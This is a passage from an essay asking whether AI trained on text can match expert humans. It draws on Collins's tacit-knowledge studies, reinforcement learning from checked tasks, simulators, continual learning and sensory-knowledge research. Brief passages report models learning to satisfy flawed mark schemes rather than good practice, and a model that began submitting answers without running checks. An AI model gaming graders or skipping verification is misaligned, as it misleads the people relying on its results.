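V-JEPA 2 also makes it harder to use LeCun's argument to show that AI needs a body. Its developers trained it on internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recorded robot movements. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, although it had no training data from either laboratory. Nearly everything it had learned came from recordings. LeCun's argument therefore counts against the strict reading, and against the extended reading to the extent that the added data is text and code, but it doesn't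 rule out the disembodied reading.

His examples of failure also have little to do with most expert work. He points to the absence of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, but TED-AI only has to do cognitive work. His complaint about agents is more relevant, because an agent that edits a company's database needs to predict what the edit will do. In software, however, actions and their results are often both text. A network trained on logs of commands and the computer's responses gets practice predicting the outcomes of actions, which is what LeCun asks of a world model.

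### What the laser papers left out

Someone may understand every word of a scientific paper and still be unable to do what it describes. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by turning toward the side they are falling to, with the sharpness of the turn proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by reading it.

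Collins looked for the same gap in physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was not hard to build, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited their North American sources. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one.

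Scientists kept some of the missing knowledge secret. One told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In other cases, the builders did not know what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be extremely precise. A British group found this machining impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

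*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a laser in which the position of a heavy capacitor mattered more than anyone reading the circuit diagram would have guessed. Most people would put the capacitor on the bench, but the laser would then fail because the wire to the top electrode was too long and had too much inductance (a resistance to rapid changes in current). Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, and their lasers could work even if they had never thought about inductance.

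A later case took much longer to resolve. From about 1980, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals rang for an extraordinarily long time after being struck. They measured a quality factor, which expresses how slowly the ringing dies away, of up to 400 million, while Western laboratories could not get above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and then twice had a Russian physicist work in its own laboratory before passing 100 million in June 1999. The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian result well before they could reproduce it, because they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on the same dispute, gave tacit knowledge less weight and called its significance "moot".

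Both cases count against the strict reading at the frontier of experimental science, since a system cannot learn from papers what the papers leave out. How serious this is depends on why the knowledge was missing. In a 2010 book, Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge by why people have not written them down.

Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten because of how people deal with one another. They may keep it secret, not realise that a reader lacks it, or not yet have noticed it themselves. Most of the laser builders' knowledge was of this kind, and it can eventually be written down. By 1974 Collins could cite a new article on the TEA laser that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build from it, and began by telephoning the people who had written it. After the sapphire study, Collins also suggested that slightly fuller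 experimental reports would help others repeat a result. AI developers pay experts to write down what they know, which achieves the same thing at greater expense.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Cyclists can't put this knowledge into words, but engineers can still build a machine that balances. Most remote work needs little somatic knowledge.

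Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind for a text-trained system to acquire, because it belongs to a community and changes as the community does. A written description of it starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. Cycling through city traffic requires this kind of knowledge, since the gap a driver will leave for a cyclist depends on local habits. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins sees individuals as parasites who feed on knowledge located in society.

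### Passing as a physicist

Collins then became an example of how much someone can learn about a field by talking to its experts. Since 1972 he had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their instruments. But he could discuss their work over dinner, and he began to wonder whether a physicist could tell him from a colleague.

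*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins, a sociologist, and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read the paired answers without names and tried to pick out the sociologist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose the physicist.

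By 2015 Collins was spending less time with the physicists, so he took a second test with eight new questions. This time other people answered too, and the markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
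| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists (average) | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

Collins came close to the specialists and well ahead of the astronomers and astrophysicists, although those scientists worked in the same department as the specialists. The gap is wide even though the groups are tiny. The right-hand column shows that the social scientists could not tell the real experts from anyone else, so a layperson's impression that a chatbot sounds like a physicist is very weak evidence of its expertise.

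Collins had what he calls interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to it. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares interactional expertise to fluency in a language. Interactional expertise is useful in its own right, since peer reviewers and managers of large scientific projects often have to judge work they could not do themselves.

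The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat countered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was severely disabled from birth but became fully fluent through conversation. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) agrees with part of each position. He argues that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, because people with different bodies would do and discuss different things, but that an individual can learn the language without having such a body. This supports the hope that a machine can learn a field from language, though Collins has since added that Madeleine still had a human brain, which evolved in creatures with human bodies.

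Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that language models don't learn language in the right way: "Learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation." Children and young scientists learn in small groups whose members trust one another and describe things consistently. The internet contains opinions of every kind, including those of cranks and liars, and a model trained on all of it has no obvious way to tell which to trust. On this view, a learner benefits from hearing fewer opinions. Collins regards the later stages of training, in which people correct a model's answers, as a late and imperfect substitute for socialisation. He also thinks that machines able to follow speech and recognise objects might one day come closer to being socialised.

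The line between conversing with experts and contributing to their field falls in a different place for a machine. Collins could talk fluently about physics but could not do the calculations or write a physics paper, whereas language models can do both. Most of the work in theoretical physics, law and mathematics consists of producing text, so a system that has learned only from language may be able to contribute to these fields as well as converse about them. In experimental physics, it would still need someone else to do physical tasks such as hanging the sapphire.

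### Dismissing a paper unread

Fluency also requires knowing whom to ignore. Late in 2010 a physics professor sent Collins a published paper arguing that the billion-dollar gravitational-wave detectors could never work, because their light travels through a vacuum. The equations were in order and the style was professional. Collins forwarded it to a dozen specialists and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, as Collins reports in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*. Only two had heard of the journal, one had heard of the professor and nobody had heard of the paper.

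The physicists' reasons for dismissing the paper had little to do with its equations. The professor cited himself heavily, along with a small set of obscure papers, and the journal published work that others had rejected. The physicists also thought the time for challenging relativity had passed decades ago. One respondent found the abstract suspiciously defensive.

Collins and Thorne base their case about language models on these replies. They list eight reasons for setting the paper aside and argue that nearly all of them depend on tacit knowledge that physicists pick up in conversation. For example, a reader who has never heard of a journal can count that against a paper only if they know which journals a specialist ought to have heard of. Language models are trained on what physicists publish but do not take part in these conversations. They may reach similar judgements from the statistics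 of published text, but Collins and Thorne think physicists would not trust such a filter, since it would also screen out every radical new idea.

Judging a written message can depend on knowing who wrote it. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in 2015, Collins saved 104 of the physicists' emails from the first two days. He roughly knew only 20 of the 45 senders, whereas a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could read every email, but he often could not tell how seriously to take it. When he told one physicist that a certain argument was weird, the physicist replied that it was less weird considering who had made it.

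The argument from the fringe paper is weaker than it looks, because several of the physicists made checks that a computer with a search engine could also make. Collins records that one looked up the professor online and another skimmed the journal's website and noticed the same few names in issue after issue. The journal had published an open letter complaining of censorship by the scientific establishment. The professor's forty most recent papers on the main physics preprint server were all in its least selective category. All of this was public. Collins has some contrary evidence, since an experienced physicist from another field searched for the professor and saw "no obvious red flags". But one person's quick search is weak evidence of what a system could find by reading all fifty of the professor's papers and comparing them with the rest of the field.

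Collins and Thorne asked the language models in their study questions about vaccines and a game show. They did not give a model the paper and ask whether a specialist should spend time on it, though this would have been easy.

### The goat after the apocalypse

The Monty Hall problem is a game show puzzle with three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, even though the contestant could have seen the car through them. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think the models learned the answer from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or a developer put in the correction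 by hand, and that the models had not become better at reasoning.

To test this they needed a twist that nobody had written about. In April 2025 they gave 20 models the original puzzle with one change, which was that the players were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching to get the car. Collins and Thorne also collected ten usable answers from people, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat and needs no petrol. (A contestant who wants a goat should stay put, since the first box contains one two times out of three.)

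The comparison that produced this striking contrast was not quite even. The people had just heard an explanation of the ordinary puzzle, which may have made them look for a catch. Fourteen replied, and Collins and Thorne excluded four of the replies, including a bare "yes" from someone who may have reasoned as the models did. The 20 models came from about ten companies, so they were not 20 independent attempts. One of Collins's own experiments also produced the opposite result. He told ChatGPT that the doors were solid but that the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and it immediately answered that this would reveal where the goats were. Probably no one had discussed that version online, and Collins and Thorne admit that they do not know how ChatGPT did it.

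Developers have replaced the models in this test several times, and repeating the same puzzle would no longer settle much. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve it within a year or two of publication, because the answer would by then be in the training data. If a current model mentions the goat's milk, it may have worked out the answer or learned it from their paper. A fair test would need a new puzzle each time, with people and models answering on equal terms.

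Mathematics provides better evidence, and it goes against the paper's broader claim. Collins and Thorne write that language models fail on kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. But OpenAI's recent models have produced major results in mathematics that no earlier document contained. Collins and Thorne do allow an exception for "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree so fully on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics may also qualify, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. But if the exception covers both fields, it already covers a large share of the world's top experts.

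Their narrower claim is more convincing. New experimental knowledge begins in conversation between a few people, and a model that learns only from published text will get it late or not at all. Better reasoning does not change this, although it may sometimes help a model infer what the conversation was about. Access to the conversation would change it, and a research group could in principle give a model its emails and recordings of its meetings. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among the gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did for 45 years. They think the model, like Collins, would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before joining the specialists.

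## The case that practice, not a body, is what text lacks

Apprentices listen to experts, but they also learn by trying things, seeing what happens and adjusting. In many fields they can practice at a desk, as when a programmer runs code or a mathematician checks a proof. This suggests a position between the two earlier ones, in which text gives a system a good starting point and practice supplies the rest. The system needs something that responds to its actions, but that can be software, so it doesn't need a body. Anyone who takes this position gives up the strict reading and defends the extended one.

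### Results instead of opinions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the case for practice. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but they doubt that imitation can take it much further, because no human data contains the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks every step.

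Silver and Sutton care most about where a system's training score comes from. An expert who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is guessing, whereas a report of how the baked cake tasted is what they call a grounded reward. They argue that training on experts' guesses usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover recipes that the expert underrates. This overstates the limit a little, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. But a system trained on the expert opinion of a thousand years ago might well have explained physics in theistic terms, and more opinions from the same experts would not have corrected it.

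Few of their examples require a body. The possible rewards include exam results, profits and error rates, and the possible actions include running code and operating a telescope remotely.

Sutton has since become more critical of language models. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also denied that text is a good starting point. He said researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later, but in practice those who do get locked into the human knowledge. Patel replied that a model trained on text gets some answers right, which gives practice something to build on. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation.

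### How a checked task teaches

A reinforcement learning experiment supports Patel on this point. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on real bug reports from a Python library called xarray. For each report, the model made sixteen parallel attempts at a repair, each with a fresh copy of the code. In each attempt, it searched the files, edited them and ran tests until it submitted a repair or ran out of turns. A grading program ran the project's own tests on each repair, and training favoured the attempts that beat the average score. This practice raised the model's success rate on bugs it had not yet attempted from 13.4% to 21.8%.

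If all sixteen attempts score zero, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in the round is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If p is one in a hundred, that is about 15%. If p is one in a million, it is about one round in 62,500. A network that had never read any code would succeed far less than once in a million attempts, so it would almost never begin to improve. Partial credit helps, and Sutton would add that an agent can learn from everything it observes, not only from its score. Still, with the methods developers now use, training on text makes success common enough for practice to work.

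Long tasks cause a different problem. The score applies to the whole attempt, so the useless steps in a successful repair become more likely along with the useful ones, and only many more attempts can separate them. Sutton's remedy is a value function, V, which estimates from any position how well things will eventually turn out. The system can then score each step immediately by

δ = r + V(next position) − V(present position)

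where r is any reward received at that step. A chess player who captures a queen becomes more likely to win and can learn from the move before the game ends. Sutton thinks that the founder of a company can learn in this way during the ten years before it pays off. But the system also has to learn V from outcomes. A chess program can finish millions of games, whereas no one has seen the end of millions of ten-year companies.

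Code and mathematics suit this training because automatic checks take little compute and are usually right, and the model can start again from a fresh copy after a mistake. AI's most striking research results so far have come in mathematics. Even in these fields, a check can go wrong. One of Mirtaheri and colleagues' database tasks was to count loans by type of card, with no order specified for the results. In the attempts they describe, the model counted correctly (16 gold, 154 other) but failed because the grader required the larger number first. Such errors are much more likely in a mark scheme for a legal brief or a treatment plan, and the model will learn to satisfy the scheme whether or not it matches good practice.

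### One minute or five years

Some fields also give results much faster than others. The table assumes that each trial must wait for the result of the last one.

| Result | Time to get it | Sequential trials in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A software test | 1 minute | about 525,000 |
| An overnight laboratory test | 1 day | 365 |
| Quarterly sales | 3 months | 4 |
| Whether patients survive five years | 5 years | 0 |

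The first figure is generous, since a model may need longer than a minute to write the program. The gap is still enormous, and running trials in parallel does not close it. A study of 10,000 patients gives 10,000 results, but they arrive too late to change those patients' treatment. Forty years allow only eight rounds of correction. Silver and Sutton accept this limit and suggest that the time needed for drug trials may act as a natural brake on AI's self-improvement.

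But doctors have to wait the same five years. In the meantime, a cancer specialist learns from scans taken after a few weeks, from published trials and from colleagues. A system could read the same trials and, with a hospital's permission, the same scans. Slow results rule out the quick route to expertise that works for software, but they favour the doctor only if the doctor learns more from each case. Sutskever has complained that models generalise much worse than people, which suggests that doctors may learn more.

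### Practising in a simulator

When real results are slow or mistakes are expensive, a system might practise in a simulator, and a language model might serve as that simulator. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested this idea in five environments where all actions and responses are text. For four of them, they collected 40,000 to 70,000 records per environment of GPT-4o attempting tasks, including its failures. For the fifth, they used an existing public dataset. They then trained small language models to predict the environment's next response.

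| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples | Small model trained on records | Success kept in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| School science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| Text adventure | 49% | 70.6% | 92% |
| Online shop | 57% | 79.1% | 67% |
| Software tools | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The middle columns show how often the predicted response matched the real one exactly, which is a strict standard when several wordings would be acceptable. For the last column, AI agents worked inside the small model's simulator, and Li and colleagues replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The column gives the replays' success rate as a percentage of the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment.

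These results count against Sutton's claim that language models can't predict what will happen. They also show the limits of ordinary text, because Claude did worse than a much smaller model trained on records of actions and their results.

The simulators were also useful. In the online shop, an agent cannot undo a purchase. When GPT-4-turbo could test a purchase in the simulator up to twice before paying, its success rate rose from 18% to 33%. With up to fifty tests, the rate was only 26%. A thousand simulated runs of the science experiments trained a new agent about as well as a thousand real ones. Agents that learned to predict their environment before starting reinforcement learning were also more successful in the end.

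The main failure was in the shop, where the simulator could not generate realistic search results and drifted away from the real site. When Li and colleagues started it with real search results, GPT-4o kept nearly all of its success, up from 56%. A simulator trained only on records of GPT-4o's behaviour also worked poorly for weaker agents, because they took actions that GPT-4o never took. In the science experiments, GPT-4o-mini kept 49% of its success with that simulator, and 81% when the records came from four different agents.

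But all five environments are computer programs, and the ice in the science experiments melts according to rules that programmers wrote. Learning those rules is much easier than learning how a tumour responds to a drug. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton and his former student Javed object that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world. When engineers build a driving simulator, test the car on real roads and then correct the simulator, the engineers are the ones learning from experience. Sutton and Javed would rather the agent built its own simulator and kept correcting it.

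### Paying experts for what they have not written down

Javed also objects that artificial data depends on human experts to decide which of it is good. This objection is serious for a system meant to go beyond human knowledge, but less so for one meant to match existing experts, because developers can hire those experts. Labelbox, a company that advertised in Patel's interview with Sutton, offers practice environments and a "massive network of subject-matter experts" to train AI agents.

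The simplest thing to buy is a worked answer. A tax lawyer can write one that includes the checks a published opinion would leave out. Developers can also show an expert two answers and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a separate scoring model, which gives each answer a number s so that

probability that the expert prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The scoring model can then grade millions of attempts that no expert will read. Experts don't have to explain their choices, so this method can pick up knowledge they could not put into words. For example, a laser builder comparing two wiring plans might reject the one with the capacitor on the bench just because it looked wrong.

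Experts can also write entire practice tasks, including the starting documents and a mark scheme. A lawyer writing a mark scheme has to decide, perhaps for the first time, which omissions would lose the case and which are merely untidy. This brings out much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't.

It takes time, however. For *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) had two or three specialists review each test task for realism and for whether experience would help. Each specialist spent a little over two hours on every round of review. The quality of paid data also depends on who is willing to do the work. If the developer hires competent professionals, the model learns their standards, which may not be those of the best people in the field. Rankings and mark schemes are still opinions formed before anyone has seen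 the result, so Silver and Sutton's objection to the cake rating applies to them too.

### Learning on the job

Even paid experts cannot supply the quirks of a particular firm. Sutton says this is because the world is far too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. Researchers call learning on the job continual learning, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines as increasing competence as the world changes. Earlier researchers mostly studied how a network could learn a new task without losing an old one, because adjusting the parameters for new material can damage what they already store, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

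Partly for this reason, a model's parameters usually stay fixed once customers are using it. *Memento-Skills* (2026) also cites the cost and complexity of constant updates. One exception, according to Javed, is the coding company Cursor, which has updated some of its models using large batches of data from many users, but one user's preferences then have to compete with everyone else's. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build networks that learn continually. They believe forgetting can be prevented if each parameter learns at its own speed and the network keeps adding new random units, but they have yet to show this in a large language model.

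A fixed model can still keep notes and read them before each task. But notes are text, so the model is in the same position as the physicists who tried to build a laser from papers. It can use only what it recorded in earlier sessions. Employees also develop habits they never write down, while a fixed model needs the same reminders every time, and these take up limited space in its prompt.

Asawa and colleagues measured how much experience helps current systems. In one of their six domains, a system answers forty questions about a database with confusing labels, and halfway through, the database changes. To separate learning from existing ability, they compare each system with a copy of itself that starts every question afresh:

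gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the full history of its earlier work in its prompt. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. Systems often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback had pointed them out. The study did not test systems that update their parameters, and stronger models have appeared since.

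### Whether notes are enough

Defenders of notes think the parameters don't need to change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can use a well-managed memory to take in feedback, refine strategies and resolve contradictions. Notes are also easier to correct, since anyone can delete a false one. Knowledge stored in parameters is difficult to update selectively, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent that remembered corrections to its earlier work succeeded 2.6 times as often as one that could only look things up in a fixed collection. With memory, agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks that they had previously failed.

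A November 2026 study by Mirtaheri and colleagues compares the two approaches directly. A small model worked through 109 tasks in four environments, including the xarray bugs, with records of its earlier attempts in its prompt, updates to its parameters, or both.

| What carried over from earlier tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Updated parameters | 37.0% |
| Records in the prompt | 49.4% |
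| Both | 51.6% |

This is good evidence for the defenders of notes, since the records account for most of the improvement. But the records also led the model to skip checks. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking, and the model still used what it had learned about its surroundings.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports less favourable results for methods that change only the prompt. One of them, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when training moved on to biology. Only one method finished with all three subjects at or above their starting level, and it updated the model's parameters while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

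The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the model in one environment at a time, where old records stay relevant, while the other study moved it between unrelated subjects. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar hazard, in which a rule learned from one kind of programming error turns up in the prompt for another kind. Notes seem to work well for learning how a particular workplace operates, and less well for learning a new skill without disturbing an old one. A top expert needs to do both kinds of learning, over a much longer period than these experiments cover. The longest sequence Asawa and colleagues describe is 90 radio scans.

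## Whether text conveys sensory and hands-on knowledge

An AI system can practice repairing code with software, but software can't let it smell a rose or feel a bolt start to slip. A system without a body has to learn about such things from what people have recorded, or only from what they have written if "trained on text" is taken strictly. Researchers have tested how much of this knowledge can be learned from language, first by studying blind people and more recently language models.

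### What people born blind know about colour

Blind adults know that orange is more like red than like blue, and since no other sense reveals colour, they probably learned this from language. Such research has not supported John Locke's view that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that yellow was a texture. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes an experiment at Johns Hopkins University in which people born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. According to Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, the participants could also make such judgements about a new object if they knew what kind of object it was.

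People born blind know much less about the colours of particular animals. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals. Each person sorted the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The middle column of the table gives the correlation between the two groups' sortings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column gives a score for how easily sighted people put each feature into words, which is higher when they use few words and agree on which ones.

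| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest of the three to describe. They should have done best on it if they learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is pink. Inference also misses fine distinctions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) points out that in Kim and colleagues' research, both blind and sighted people thought elephants were larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people thought bears were larger than cows.

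Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied that the language of sighted people is little help in learning the typical colours of animals, possibly because people rarely mention what everyone can see. They are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green, and some smaller language models do call bananas green. Larger models usually get such facts right. GPT-4, for example, answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. Written text therefore does contain these facts, but so rarely that a learner has to read a huge amount to pick them up. A large model may do better than a blind person on this kind of sensory knowledge.

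In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and bright colours served a purpose in only one of each pair. Blind adults, sighted adults and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects for which they served a purpose.

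The agreement was good but not complete. A blind person's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. The average correlation between one person's answers and GPT-4's was 0.50, whether or not the person could see. Blind people tended to explain their estimates by what the maker of the object wanted, for example to catch a child's attention. (GPT-4 explained its estimate for the manual by referring to the manuals it had seen.)

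Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) reports a strong match between GPT-4's colour associations and people's, but treats GPT-4 as a model of language and vision. If that is right, GPT-4's success supports the disembodied reading more than the strict one.

Blind people are also an imperfect stand-in for a text-trained system, because they can learn about objects by touch. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind participants used gestures less often than sighted ones to represent animals and objects too large to handle, but the two groups gestured equally often for objects that people can pick up.

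### Rating words for smell and movement

GPT-3.5 is a cleaner test of what text can teach because OpenAI pretrained it without images. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 English words by GPT-3.5 and three other models with human ratings from two existing surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Some questions did not involve a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others asked how much people experience the thing a word refers to through a sense such as smell or touch, or through movements of body parts such as the legs, hands or mouth.

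Because people's ratings differ, Xu and colleagues tested for each feature whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Pretraining data | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
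| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models trained only on text did not reach the human standard for any sense or movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was especially difficult because people may write about it less, or because concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. More or better text could improve the models' results under the first explanation but not the second.

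The contribution of the images is less clear. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the study, reports that for how strongly people experience something by sight, the correlation with the average human rating was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For leg movements, it rose less, from 0.38 to 0.58. In the published version, the models improved most on the features most closely tied to vision. How closely a feature was tied to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's two models and 26% between Google's. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, accept this as evidence that vision enriches what a model learns from language.

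But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI did not disclose, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, failed on every sense. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek pretrained that model on text, so better training on text may explain much of the improvement that Xu and colleagues credit to images.

Inaccurate ratings also don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how they experienced things, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how "human beings" experience those things instead. A model may know that people smell roses and still misjudge where people would put "rose" on a scale from 0 to 5. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a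 model's other ratings. The added data were words and numbers, so this result favours the extended reading.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer models on abstract concepts. When the models had to come up with a concept's properties, their answers differed greatly from those of people, who draw more on bodily and emotional experience. The models matched people much more closely when they only had to give ratings. Two of the models also had internal features related to the senses, bodily states and social life. Newer models may therefore hold more sensory knowledge than they use without being prompted to.

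Qiu (2025) goes further and argues that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone, citing a close match with human judgements and brain activity. This is compatible with the word ratings, because a model can place "rose" correctly among thousands of other concepts and still misjudge how much smell matters to the concept.

### Rough fruit and half a number 3

Giving ratings is very different from what experts do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, instead wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a scene. One asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Another asks which way the lower half opens if someone cuts the number 3 in half horizontally. The questions contain no pictures, so text-only models can take the same test. A thousand concern vision, and the rest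 concern hearing, touch, taste and smell.

| Who answered | All questions | Vision | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven graduate students | 86.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (text and images) | 69.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-Max (text) | 68.7% | 61.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max (text and images) | 64.7% | 55.3% | 88.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 50.5% | 39.5% | 77.9% |

Yang and colleagues stress how far the best models were behind people overall, but the last column deserves as much attention. It shows that the best models equalled or slightly beat the students on hearing, touch, taste and smell, though none of the models had these senses. This may be because people write a great deal about things like sour fruit and loud frying pans. Most of the marks the models lost were on vision, the one sense for which some of them had training data.

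The hardest questions were more about space than sight, such as what happens to a shape when someone folds, cuts or turns it, or where a person's elbows are when their hands are behind their back. Claude answered that half a 3 opens upward, but it opens to the left. Captioned photographs don't teach this well, because a caption names what is in the picture and rarely describes what would happen if someone turned it.

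Yang and colleagues also tested four pairs of models, each made up of a text model and an image model built directly on top of it. These pairs give a fairer test of whether training on images helps than the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The image models scored 2.3 percentage points higher on average. Most of them were small, though, and a better way of training on images might help more.

Further training on part of the written test had a much larger effect, raising GPT-4o-mini's score on the remaining questions from 58% to 79%. On the three spatial topics it reached only 67%, compared with 91% for people. Its score on colour attributes, such as how burgundy differs from red, rose from 57% to 100%. The students scored 66% on that topic, which suggests that the model had partly learned how the question writers thought. The same training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models' scores.

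The newest models in this test date from 2024, so the scores are better evidence of which questions are hard for a system without a body than of how well current models would do. If the weakness in spatial reasoning persists, it matters for matching experts such as surgeons and mechanical engineers, who must constantly imagine how an object will look from another side.

### Explaining what experts do

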